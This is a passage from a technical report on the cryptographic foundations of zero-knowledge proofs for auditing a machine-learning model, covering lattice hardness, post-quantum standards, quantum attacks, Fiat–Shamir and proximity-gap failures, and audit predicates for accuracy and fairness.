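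Widely held beliefs about hardness can also be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI had checked the proof by computer, but outside experts had not yet examined it. The new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

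### Ajtai's and Regev's theorems

Ajtai's theorem shows that solving random instances of SIS is at least as hard as solving the hardest instances of a certain lattice problem. Its modern form applies to SIS with m equations, a length bound β and a modulus q that exceeds β by a suitable polynomial factor. If an efficient algorithm solves random instances with non-negligible probability, then an efficient algorithm can find m linearly independent vectors in every m-dimensional lattice, the longest of which is at most γ times as long as it has to be, where γ is roughly β√m.

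The main idea works in one dimension. The whole numbers form a lattice whose shortest nonzero vector is 1. Suppose an attacker knows only the vector 100, wants a shorter one, and has a program that solves SIS modulo 10.

1. The attacker divides the numbers from 0 to 99 into ten cells of width 10 and picks random lattice points, say 37, 52 and 14.
2. These lie in cells 3, 5 and 1. The cell numbers are random modulo 10, so (3, 5, 1) is a random SIS matrix with one row.
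3. The program returns the short solution (−2, 1, 1), since −6 + 5 + 1 = 0.
4. The attacker combines the points in the same way. The result, −74 + 52 + 14 = −8, is a lattice vector of length 8.

The cell numbers cancel, leaving only a small combination of the points' positions within their cells. (In general, the cell numbers add up to a multiple of 10, and the attacker subtracts the corresponding multiple of 100.) In m dimensions the cells are small boxes, and each box number gives one column of A. The attacker repeats the procedure with the shorter vectors until they are too short for the box numbers to be random.

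Regev's 2005 theorem does the same for LWE. Suppose an efficient algorithm solves random instances with m secret numbers and errors of typical size αq, where αq is at least 2√m. Then an efficient quantum algorithm finds short vectors in every m-dimensional lattice to within a factor of roughly m/α. Because the reduction needs a quantum computer, the theorem supports the hardness of LWE only if lattice problems are hard for quantum computers too. In *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of post-quantum assumptions, Fernandez notes that later reductions avoid the quantum step for some parameters.

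These theorems show that lattice problems cannot be hard in general but easy for the random matrices that a commitment uses. Factoring has no comparable guarantee, since nobody knows how to turn the hardest numbers into random products of two primes. Discrete logarithms have a guarantee only within a single group, where an attacker who can solve random instances can solve any g^a by multiplying it by g^r for a random r and subtracting r from the answer. The guarantee does not carry over from one elliptic curve to another, so a particular curve may still be weak.

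Similar theorems for the module versions of SIS and LWE cover only worst-case problems on module lattices. An attack that exploits the repeated structure of these lattices could make both the random instances and the worst-case problems easy.

### Whether the reductions are too loose

Critics object that the reductions are too loose to justify the parameters used in practice. Peikert gives the example of a reduction from a worst-case problem in dimension d to a random one in dimension 10d. Gao, Feng and Hu (2026), in *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in 2^(0.7314n+o(n)) Time*, improved the best proven running time for the worst case from 2^d to about 2^(0.73d). If no algorithm can do better, the worst lattices in dimension 100 take about 2^73 operations. The reduction would then guarantee only about 2^73 operations for random instances in dimension 1,000, even though the best practical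 attacks need about 2^292. If the reduction also had to run the solver 2^40 times, the guarantee would fall to 2^33 operations, which a laptop can perform in seconds.

The usual reply is that designers use the theorems to choose the distribution of random instances and the best known attacks to choose their size. A badly chosen distribution could have a weakness that larger instances would not fix, and the theorems rule this out.

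The reply is reasonable but does not fully cover deployed schemes, many of which violate the theorems' conditions. *KyFrog* (2025) proposes an encryption scheme that uses 1,024 secret numbers and errors with a standard deviation of 1.4. For that many secret numbers, Regev's theorem requires a standard deviation of more than 25. The evidence for the scheme's security is therefore how the known attacks perform against it, and the theorem supports it only by analogy.

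### Lattice reduction and block size

The standard attack on SIS starts with a basis of long vectors and shortens them. In the earlier equation 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 11x₃ + 14x₄ = 0 (mod 17), elimination gives the solutions (4, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting twice the second from the first gives (0, 1, −2, 0), which has length √5, while the first has length √17. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, repeats such subtractions and reorders the vectors until neither step helps. It is fast, but in high dimensions the vectors it finds are far longer than the shortest ones.

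BKZ improves on LLL by working on one block of b vectors at a time. It finds the shortest vector in the block's b-dimensional lattice, inserts it into the basis and moves on to the next block. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but take exponentially longer. According to Fernandez, sieving, the best search method, takes about 2^(0.292b) operations on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.257b) on a quantum computer.

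As an example, take a commitment to the binary digits of a million 8-bit weights with q = 2^32. To break binding, an attacker needs a vector no longer than about 2,828. A designer who wants 128 bits of security can estimate the number of rows as follows:

1. Since 0.292 × 439 is about 128, any successful attack should need a block size of at least 439.
2. An attacker may set most of the eight million unknowns to zero and keep only d of them. BKZ then finds a vector of length about δ^d · q^(m/d), where δ depends on the block size and is about 1.0037 for b = 439.
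3. Keeping more unknowns makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. With m = 192 rows, the attacker does best with d = 1,069, where each factor is about 54.
4. The resulting vector has length about 2,880, slightly too long to break the commitment.

192 rows are just enough, and the commitment is 768 bytes. LLL alone would find a vector of length about 2^28. With the 1,024 rows used in earlier examples, an attacker would need a block size of about 3,900 and more than 2^1,100 operations.

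The calculation also shows that accepting longer vectors requires more rows. If the proof system's limit on the committed vector's length is so loose that SIS must be hard at a bound of 2^20, the designer needs 582 rows instead of 192.

This method counts a single search and ignores the sieve's memory, which would have to hold about 2^91 vectors for b = 439, so a real attack would need more resources. But the calculation assumes that nobody finds a better algorithm. A quantum sieve would already reduce the 128 bits to about 113. Designers use software called the lattice estimator, which compares many attacks and reports the one that needs the least computation. *KyFrog* reports an estimate of about 325 bits from this software and warns that such figures are heuristic, not lower bounds on the true difficulty.

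### NIST's standards and the withdrawn quantum attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave cryptanalysts a strong reason to study these problems in 2016, when it began a public competition for schemes that resist quantum computers. According to Cloudflare's *NIST’s first post-quantum standards* (2024), teams submitted 82 algorithms to the first round, and NIST published the first three standards on 13 August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions.

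Fernandez recounts that in 2022, researchers broke two of the competitors: Rainbow, a finalist, in an average of 53 hours on a laptop, and SIKE, which had reached the fourth round. Neither scheme used lattices. The lattice schemes survived the same scrutiny, which is evidence that Module-LWE and Module-SIS, on which ML-DSA also relies, are hard. It is weaker evidence for the security of a lattice commitment with a different ring and different sizes, and it is not evidence that vanishing SIS is hard.

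The most serious scare over the hardness of LWE came in April 2024, when Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain ratios of modulus to error. Had the algorithm worked, then by Regev's theorem it would also have approximated short vectors in every d-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about d^4.5. Aaronson (2024) notes in *That IACR preprint* that the best factor anyone had achieved in polynomial time was exponential in d. The algorithm would not quite have broken the main lattice cryptosystems, because they use different parameters.

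Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the claim. In 2025, another researcher proposed a replacement for the faulty step, but it needs extra information that an attacker would not normally have.

A similar episode followed in August 2026, when Simon (2026) claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* to solve a quantum problem to which Regev had reduced a lattice problem in 2002. The claim was taken seriously because Simon's 1994 algorithm had inspired Shor's. Within days, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the method cannot work, because it barely uses two thirds of the classical data it would need. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that Simon's reply does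 not overcome this obstacle.

Such refutations show that experts check these claims quickly, but not that the problems are hard, because another algorithm could still succeed. In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Schneier (2024) was not surprised by Chen's claim and argued that lattice schemes had received too little analysis to justify confidence in them.

### Attacks on algebraic structure

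Most of the successful attacks have exploited extra structure. A simple example is ring SIS with polynomials in which X⁴ = 1 instead of −1. Multiplying by X then just shifts the four coefficients cyclically, so multiplying any polynomial by 1 + X + X² + X³ gives the sum of the polynomial's coefficients times 1 + X + X² + X³.

In an instance with four polynomials whose coefficients add up to 3, 5, 11 and 14 modulo 17, an attacker only has to solve 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 11x₃ + 14x₄ = 0 (mod 17). One solution is (1, 0, 0, 1), so placing 1 + X + X² + X³ in the first and fourth positions solves the ring problem. With 64 coefficients per polynomial, the same attack would reduce 64 equations to one. LaBRADOR prevents this by treating X^64 as −1.

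That rule does not make every scheme safe. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer and longtime critic of structured lattices, points out on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that a quantum computer could break Gentry's 2009 encryption system in polynomial time when the system uses a ring of this type. Gentry's system relies on ideal lattices, which are more restricted than the module lattices in NIST's standards.

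In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a lattice signature scheme under consideration by NIST. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model discovered an unexploited symmetry of HAWK's lattice. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the necessary block size and withdrew the scheme on 29 July. HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of recognising a disguised lattice, not on SIS or LWE, and the attack doesn't carry over to other schemes.

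Anthropic's next result, in November 2026, was a quantum algorithm for problems closer to those that commitments use. It applies to module lattices over rings in which X^D = −1 and D is a power of two. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by independent cryptographers, gives its running time as roughly D^(log D) when the number of polynomials per vector is fixed. Ignoring constants, doubling D from 2^15 to 2^16 would raise this running time from 2^225 to 2^256, whereas it would square the running time of a sieve.

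The algorithm doesn't threaten existing key sizes. The group found that using it to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. These standards keep D at 256 and increase security by using more polynomials, which makes the new algorithm much slower. The rings in LaBRADOR belong to the same family, with D = 64. A commitment that adds rows while keeping D small should therefore also be well outside the range where the algorithm helps, though nobody has reported a specific estimate for one.

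The long-term outlook is less reassuring, because the review group expects the attack to improve. The group also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run slightly faster than exponential time on ordinary computers, based on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the standards to change nothing for now and notes that NIST had not commented by 1 December.

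Anthropic also reported finding no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The review group counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattice problems are hard, and asks AI developers to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent. A model owner could therefore use an unstructured matrix, but would have to accept the 4 gigabytes and slower multiplication that rings were meant to avoid.

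### Quantum computers and discrete logarithms

On ordinary computers, the best known attack on discrete logarithms in a well-chosen elliptic curve with 2^256 points takes about 2^128 steps. Shor's algorithm needs few enough steps to be practical, but no one has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to run it on such a curve.

A quantum computer's basic units, physical qubits, make frequent errors, so designers combine hundreds of them into one error-corrected logical qubit. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, March 2026) presents Google's estimate for attacking a 256-bit elliptic curve. The attack would need fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. A machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier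 estimates, could finish in a few minutes.

Google kept its circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof of the claim. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, 2026) later had to patch a software bug that allowed false proofs.

The quantum computing company IonQ chose a smaller and slower design. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, estimate that 19,397 trapped-ion qubits could compute a discrete logarithm in 25.7 days with a 63% chance of success. Including failed attempts, an attacker would need about 41 days on average. According to Quantum Computing Report, the company has proved only a 40.7% chance of success, which would raise the average to about 63 days.

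Both machines are far beyond existing ones. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, and that Google's researchers warn against assuming progress will be gradual and predictable. In *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures* (2026), IonQ acknowledges that no machine can run the attack today, but links the estimate to its own hardware plans for 2028. IonQ sells quantum computers, so that date deserves some scepticism.

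One discrete logarithm would be enough to forge proofs about a committed model. With KZG, it reveals the setup secret α. With a Pedersen commitment, suppose an insurer learns the number a for which g₁ = h^a. It can then add any number t to the first weight and subtract at from the random number r without changing the commitment. By choosing t, it can give the weight polynomial whatever value a false proof requires. The result would also work against every other commitment that uses the same generators. (Pairing curves use larger numbers than the curve in these estimates, so attacking KZG would take a somewhat larger machine.)

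### A proof archived for ten years

Suppose an insurer uses blinded Pedersen commitments in 2026, passes its audit and sends a customer a proof about a denied claim. Then, in 2036, somebody builds a quantum computer that can find discrete logarithms.

The customer's verification in 2026 remains valid, but the archived proof loses value as evidence. In 2037, an insurer that never sent a proof could use a quantum computer to forge one, date it 2026 and present it in court. The customer's copy is therefore convincing only if something else establishes its age. For example, the parties could publish a hash of the proof in 2026 in a public record that nobody can alter later. A date certified only by an elliptic-curve signature would not help, because a quantum computer could forge the signature too.

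If the insurer still uses the model in 2036, it has to replace the commitment before anyone builds a machine that can break it. It can publish a new hash-based or lattice commitment and prove that both commitments contain the same weights. This proof is worthless once the old commitment no longer binds, as it would be after a leak of the KZG secret. The owner of the first such machine may not announce it.

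Planning for 2036 may also be too late. Google aims to complete its migration to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies must move the signatures on their most important systems by the end of 2031. An insurer starting now with a model it expects to use beyond 2030 would do better to choose a commitment whose binding doesn't depend on discrete logarithms.

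Hiding must hold for longer, and a failure cannot be repaired afterwards. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes attackers who record encrypted traffic now to decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. The insurer's commitments and proofs face the same risk, and a new commitment does not protect copies that a competitor has already stored. The weights may be worthless to competitors after a few years, but they can also reveal something about the claims used in training, and customers may expect their medical records to stay private for life.

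The Pedersen commitment hides the weights even from an attacker with a quantum computer in 2036, because its hiding doesn't depend on a hardness assumption. The proofs must also hide the weights without such an assumption, or the stored messages may leak them. With unblinded KZG, the attacker would learn the setup secret α and then f(α), a single value of the weight polynomial f. That value is about 255 bits, as much as 32 weights of 8 bits each. Most of a million-weight model would stay hidden, but an owner who had split the model into many small polynomials would reveal one value of each.

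A lattice commitment with a short random vector r hides the weights only while LWE remains hard, so an advance in attacks on module lattices could expose weights committed many years earlier. The owner can avoid this risk by making r long enough that the hiding does not depend on a hardness assumption. In the example with 192 rows, this takes somewhat more than 6,144 random bits, which is very little compared with the model's eight million digits.

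## Further assumptions: random oracles and error-correcting codes

A proof about a network can lose its guarantee even if lattice problems, discrete logarithms and hash collisions all stay hard. Most deployed proofs take the verifier's random challenges from a hash function, and many hash-based proofs also rely on a conjecture about error-correcting codes. In 2025, researchers showed that taking challenges from a hash function can fail for a standard kind of proof system, and that the conjecture is false as originally stated.

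### The Fiat–Shamir transform

In an interactive protocol, the verifier sends random numbers as challenges and the prover answers them. This is impractical for an insurer with thousands of customers, who would each have to be online while the insurer computes a proof. A recording of the exchange wouldn't convince a court either, because the insurer and the customer could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

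Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way round this in 1986. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the statement and all the messages it has sent so far. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the answers, so the proof becomes a single file.

In Freivalds' check, for example, the vector r would be a hash of A, B and the claimed product C. To pass with a wrong C, a prover needs (C − AB)r = 0, but changing C to fit r also changes r. If a programmer left C out of the hash, the prover would know r before choosing C. With r = (1, 0), the prover could then put any values in the second column of C.

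Even a correct hash lets a cheating prover retry in private. Suppose a false statement passes with probability 2^−40. An auditor who supplies the challenges would almost certainly catch a cheating insurer on the first attempt. With hashed challenges, the insurer can keep changing its first message and will probably find one that works after about a trillion attempts. Designers of non-interactive proofs therefore aim for an error probability of 2^−100 or 2^−128.

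### The random oracle model and its early counterexamples

The usual security proof for the transform replaces the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary party that answers each new question with fresh random bits and each repeated question with the same answer as before. A prover can then learn a challenge only by asking the oracle about the messages it intends to send, and the answer is as unpredictable as an honest verifier's choice. If each challenge lets a false proof pass with probability at most ε, a prover who asks T questions succeeds with probability at most about Tε. For ε = 2^−128 and T = 2^60, this bound is 2^−68.

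A real hash function is a short public program, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov note in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* that no known general proof bases the transform's soundness on a well-studied problem such as the discrete logarithm. Such proofs exist only for restricted types of protocol.

Cryptographers have known for decades that the difference can matter. In the early 2000s, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai designed a protocol that is sound with a live verifier but fails with every concrete hash function. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Take any sound protocol and add two rules:

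1. The prover's first message is a program.
2. The verifier accepts any claim at all if this program, run on its own text, outputs the verifier's challenge.

If the verifier picks 128 random bits after seeing the program, the second rule almost never applies. But if the challenge is the hash of the first message, the prover can send the hash function's code as that message, and the code outputs the challenge when run on its own text.

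Nobody would put such a rule into a practical protocol, so most practitioners disregarded these examples.

### Programs that compute their own challenges

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a succinct argument that nobody had designed to fail. The argument is based on GKR, which works back through a computation layer by layer. GKR can prove statements about any program of limited depth, including a program that evaluates the hash function used to generate the challenges.

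The core of the problem fits into a small example. A program outputs two numbers, v₀ and v₁, and the prover claims that both are zero. The verifier encodes the outputs as the polynomial V(x) = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀)x and checks that V(r) = 0 at a random point r. Outputs other than (0, 0) pass for at most one value of r, so the check is normally reliable. Now suppose that the program does the following:

1. It computes the commitment to its own private input, exactly as the prover does.
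2. It hashes this commitment to obtain r.
3. It outputs r and r − 1.

The polynomial is then V(x) = r − x, which is zero at r. If the challenge is 4, for example, the outputs are 4 and 3, and the verifier accepts them as two zeros. Every later step of the proof also passes, because from then on the prover makes only true statements about a computation it really ran. It doesn't need a hash collision or a second opening of the commitment. (In practice the hash also covers a description of the program, which a full attack has to take into account.)

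An auditor reading this program would be suspicious. But the three researchers also showed that, for any program and any desired output, a prover can rewrite the program so that it still gives the original result on every input but lets the prover "prove" the desired output. They conclude that any security guarantee for this kind of argument must depend on how the circuit is written, not only on what it computes.

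### Whether proofs about networks are at risk

Ordinary network layers multiply matrices, apply ReLU and normalise scores. They do not compute such a hash. If the insurer and its customers agree on an architecture, and the customer's software builds the circuit from the public description, the insurer cannot insert one. This seems to rule out the known attack, and nobody has reported an attack of this kind on a proof of ordinary inference, but that does not prove that no other attack exists.

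The reply also assumes that the circuit contains only the network. Some circuits also contain a hash function, for example to recompute a commitment to the weights inside the proof. Others need one for recursion, in which a prover keeps its proof short by proving that it has checked an earlier proof. Checking a Fiat–Shamir proof requires evaluating the hash function, so the circuit has to contain it. The random oracle model can't describe this case, because a random oracle has no code that a circuit could contain.

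Who writes the circuit also matters. If the insurer supplies a compiled circuit with millions of gates, testing it on sample inputs would not reveal that it had been rewritten, because the rewritten circuit gives the right outputs. In principle, the attack could also be hidden in the private weights. ReLU units can imitate logic gates, so a large enough network could compute a hash without any change to its architecture, but nobody has shown that such a network could carry out the attack.

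One repair is to choose a hash function with more sequential steps than the circuit has layers, so that the circuit can't evaluate it, but this makes the hash slower for the verifier too. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another, which adds a specially designed proof of work to the transform. They prove, in an extended oracle model, that their version resists the known type of attack.

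For the audit, a simpler solution is to have the auditor supply the challenges. A program can't compute random numbers that the auditor hasn't yet chosen, and an error of 2^−40 would be small enough because the insurer gets only one attempt. This wouldn't help customers, who need a proof they can check on their own. It also requires the stronger form of zero knowledge that covers verifiers who break the protocol.

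### Why hash-based proofs need a proximity gap

The Merkle tree in a hash-based commitment may contain rows that are not valid encodings. Because the verifier reads only a few columns, it can't rule out a small number of errors. It can only test that each row is close to a valid encoding, meaning that the two differ in at most a fraction γ of their positions.

The encoding is usually a Reed–Solomon code, which treats k numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at n points. The ratio k/n is the rate ρ. At rate 1/2, encoding doubles the amount of data, and any two different valid encodings differ in more than half of their positions.

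Testing every row would be expensive, so the verifier tests one random combination of them. This works only if bad rows seldom combine into a good one. Take two rows that should each contain the values of a straight line at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

f = (3, 4, 5, 7) and g = (2, 7, 12, 16)

Both f and g are wrong in the last entry, where the correct values are 6 and 17. Their errors, +1 and −1, cancel in the sum, so f + g = (5, 11, 17, 23) lies on a line. For any multiplier z other than 1, the last entry of f + zg is wrong by 1 − z, so the verifier misses the errors only if it happens to pick z = 1.

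A proximity gap guarantees that such accidents are rare. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) defines a code's proximity gap up to radius *γ* as follows. For any rows *f* and *g*, if at least *a* values of *z* bring *f* + *zg* within distance *γ* of a valid encoding, then *f* and *g* are themselves within about *γ* of valid encodings, with their errors in the same places. If the field has *q* elements, the chance of an unlucky multiplier is about *a*/*q*.

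The number a normally grows with n, because each place in the row can have its own multiplier at which the errors cancel. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) puts the resulting loss at log₂ n bits of security, or 20 bits for rows of about a million entries, and proposes a different way of combining rows that avoids this loss.

FRI needs the guarantee in every round because each round halves the list by taking a random combination of two parts. Ben-Sasson and colleagues name about a dozen blockchain proof systems that use FRI.

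### Query counts at rate 1/2

After combining the rows, the verifier checks the result at random positions. If the combined row is further than γ from every valid encoding, t independent queries all fail to detect this with probability at most (1 − γ)^t. A larger γ allows fewer queries and a shorter proof, so designers want the largest γ for which the proximity gap holds.

A row can be within the unique decoding radius, (1 − ρ)/2, of at most one valid encoding, and within the Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ, of only a short list of them. The absolute limit is capacity, 1 − ρ. Every row is at least that close to some valid encoding, because a polynomial with k coefficients can pass through any k of the n points.

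| Radius | γ at rate 1/2 | Chance that a query misses | Queries for 100 bits | Proximity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding | 0.25 | 0.75 | 241 | Proven |
| Johnson bound | 0.293 | 0.707 | 200 | Proven just below this radius |
| Capacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | Conjectured, now refuted for several families of codes |

The capacity conjecture was, in effect, that the gap continues almost to the limit. It was attractive because a designer who accepted it could halve the number of queries.

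In practice, the radius has to stay slightly below each bound, and the chance of an unlucky multiplier adds to the soundness error. Designers can also make the prover solve a puzzle before it learns the queries. A puzzle that takes 2^20 attempts makes each retry about a million times as much work, so the queries would need to provide only 80 bits of security, and the number of queries at the Johnson bound would fall from 200 to 160.

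### The refuted conjectures

The disproofs were published within about ten days of each other. On 28 October 2025, *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) gave sequences of Reed–Solomon codes for which the number of unlucky multipliers grows faster than any fixed power of n. The rates of these codes shrink towards zero, whereas practical systems use fixed rates such as 1/2, so Diamond and Gruen suggested restricting the conjecture to rates that stay above some constant.

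On 5 November, Crites and Stewart (2025) disproved three related conjectures, including one behind WHIR, a newer alternative to FRI, in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*. They proposed weaker versions that stop at a radius slightly below capacity.

Two days later, Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed that fixing the rate isn't enough. Over fields whose size is a power of two, for any power of n there is a constant rate at which a proximity gap close to capacity fails unless a exceeds roughly that power. At rate 1/16, the number of unlucky multipliers jumps from about n to almost n² at the Johnson bound itself. They left open whether prime fields, which many practical systems use, behave better. In *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026) have since found counterexamples over prime fields too, at a distance of about 1/log n from capacity.

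*Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, December 2025) has more direct practical consequences. Many systems, like Sable, store their data in a small field and draw only the challenges from a larger one. Fenzi and Sanso built a toy protocol that captures most of the complexity of real ones, and attacked it using a row that lies near many valid encodings. Such a row acts as a commitment to many polynomials at once, so a cheating prover can choose between them after seeing a challenge.

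A rough count shows why small fields are worse. At rate 1/2, with entries from a field of b elements, an average row has about 2^n / b^(ηn) valid encodings within distance 1/2 − η. This number grows exponentially in n if η is below 1/log₂ b. For a field of about 2^124 elements, the radius can therefore be at most 0.492, and 100 bits of security takes at least 103 queries. For a 31-bit prime field, the radius can be at most 0.468, and the same security takes at least 110 queries. Whether the result affects a particular system, such as Sable, depends on its code and on the radius that its query count assumes.

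### What remains proven

Proofs whose parameters stay below the Johnson bound are unaffected. Ben-Sasson and colleagues even improved their guarantees by reducing the proven maximum number of unlucky multipliers in this range from about n² to about n. For rows of a million entries, this strengthens the guarantee by roughly 20 bits, ignoring constant factors. *List-Decoding Counterexamples Yield Lower Bounds on Mutual Correlated Agreement Error* (2026) reports that other researchers have proved mutual correlated agreement, the stronger property that WHIR needs, up to the Johnson bound.

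Nobody knows whether practical codes have proximity gaps between the Johnson bound and the refuted region near capacity. Crites and Stewart, and independently Ben-Sasson and colleagues, showed that proving strong enough gaps there would also settle part of an old problem in coding theory, how many valid encodings can lie near one row, so a quick answer is unlikely. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proves that codes with randomly chosen evaluation points have proximity gaps up to capacity. Practical systems use regularly spaced points instead, because these allow much faster encoding.

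Nobody has reported using these results to forge a proof in a deployed system, but so far they have cast doubt on claimed security levels. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, Kadianakis (2025) warned that the 100 bits of security developers had advertised might be only 80. On a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, 2^100 operations take about 40,000 years and 2^80 take about two weeks.

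Moving to safer parameters is practical. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that replacing the old conjectured parameters with fully proven ones roughly doubles the proof size and the verifier's time, while the prover's time hardly changes. Moving only to the nearest parameters that the papers of early November 2025 had not refuted adds 2–3% overhead. That smaller step leaves a system exposed to the next counterexample, and Krachun and colleagues found one within six months. An insurer whose proofs are a few hundred kilobytes long has little reason to take that risk.

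Kadianakis set a target of 100 provable bits of security for Ethereum's proof systems by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year, with final proofs of at most 300 kibibytes. In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) still described nearly all hash-based systems in production as relying on proximity gaps, and said the full 128 bits were guaranteed only if the conjectures hold. The foundation has offered a prize nominally worth $1 million for settling the conjectures, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the problems it covers. The foundation also runs a public contest to raise the proven security of one specific code using AI agents, with software checking every submitted proof.

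### A missing input to the hash

A proof system can also fail because its software departs from the specification. Ciobotaru and colleagues describe a PLONK verifier that left two values out of a hash. PLONK is a general-purpose proof system that uses KZG commitments.

To prove the values of committed polynomials at two points, the prover sends one group element for each point, W₁ and W₂. Checking them separately would take extra pairing operations, so the verifier combines the checks with a challenge u. In simplified form, each check computes an error that should be zero, and the verifier tests whether

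E₁ + uE₂ = 0

If the prover fixes both errors before it learns u, they almost never cancel. But a prover that already knows u is 7 can choose errors of 7 and −1, which cancel exactly.

The specification derives u from a hash of the whole conversation, including W₁ and W₂. The faulty verifier left them out of the hash, so a cheating prover could compute u first and choose W₁ and W₂ afterwards. The attack takes two group elements that satisfy the pairing equation from any honest proof and picks W₁ and W₂ so that the combined check reduces to that pair. This requires solving two linear equations in two unknowns, which is possible whenever u is not zero and the two evaluation points differ. The attacker does not learn the setup secret α or compute a discrete logarithm.

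Ciobotaru and colleagues wrote a working demonstration that forges a proof for any public input the attacker chooses, and the faulty verifier always accepts it. Auditors found the flaw in September 2023, before the verifier was released. It was intended for Linea, a network that processes Ethereum transactions. The maintainers of gnark, the affected software library, confirmed the flaw and published a critical security advisory in October 2023. A corrected version now includes the missing values.

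Programmers can easily make this mistake because only the verifier uses u, and only to save work, so they may assume it needs less care than the challenges the prover must answer. Ciobotaru and colleagues recommend treating all challenges alike and hashing the full public statement and every earlier message. In the insurer's case, the hash would have to cover the published commitment, the customer's data, the decision and everything the insurer sends before each challenge.

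## Proving accuracy, fairness and robustness

Even if the commitment is binding and the software is correct, an accepted proof establishes only the predicate that the auditor chose. "The model is 95% accurate" could mean that it decides 95% of the auditor's test claims correctly, or that it will do so for next year's claims. A proof system can check the first directly, but the second also requires statistics. An auditor may also want to know that no small change to a claim would alter the decision. This is a statement about every input in a region, so proving it requires a mathematical analysis of the network.

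### Accuracy and demographic parity on a fixed dataset

The accuracy predicate in the insurer's audit equals 1 if error(h, S), the model's share of mistakes on a set S of claims, is at most a threshold t. A common predicate for fairness is demographic parity, which compares the approval rates of two groups. Suppose S contains n₀ claims from men and n₁ from women, and the model approves a₀ and a₁ of them. Then

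gap(h, S) = |a₀/n₀ − a₁/n₁|

and f(h, S) equals 1 if the gap is at most t. If the model approves 480 of 600 claims from men and 300 of 400 from women, the rates are 80% and 75%, and the gap is 5 percentage points. The prover can avoid the divisions by showing that |a₀n₁ − a₁n₀| is at most t · n₀n₁. Here both sides equal 12,000 if t is 5%.

For either predicate, the insurer proves the model's output on every claim in S and then proves that it counted correctly. A sound proof of accuracy shows that the committed model agrees with the auditor's labels often enough on S, even if some of those labels are wrong. A sound proof of demographic parity shows that the two groups' approval rates on S are close. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the labels, so a model that approves claims at random would probably pass. A perfectly accurate model could fail, because a larger share of one group's claims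 may be valid.

### Models that pass the audit and fail afterwards

The auditor cares about S mainly as a sample of the claims that the insurer will decide later. Luck and colleagues showed that results on S can be misleading when the provider knows S before committing to a model. They produced decision trees with more than 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. In similar experiments, the fairness gap was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 1, the largest possible value, on fresh data.

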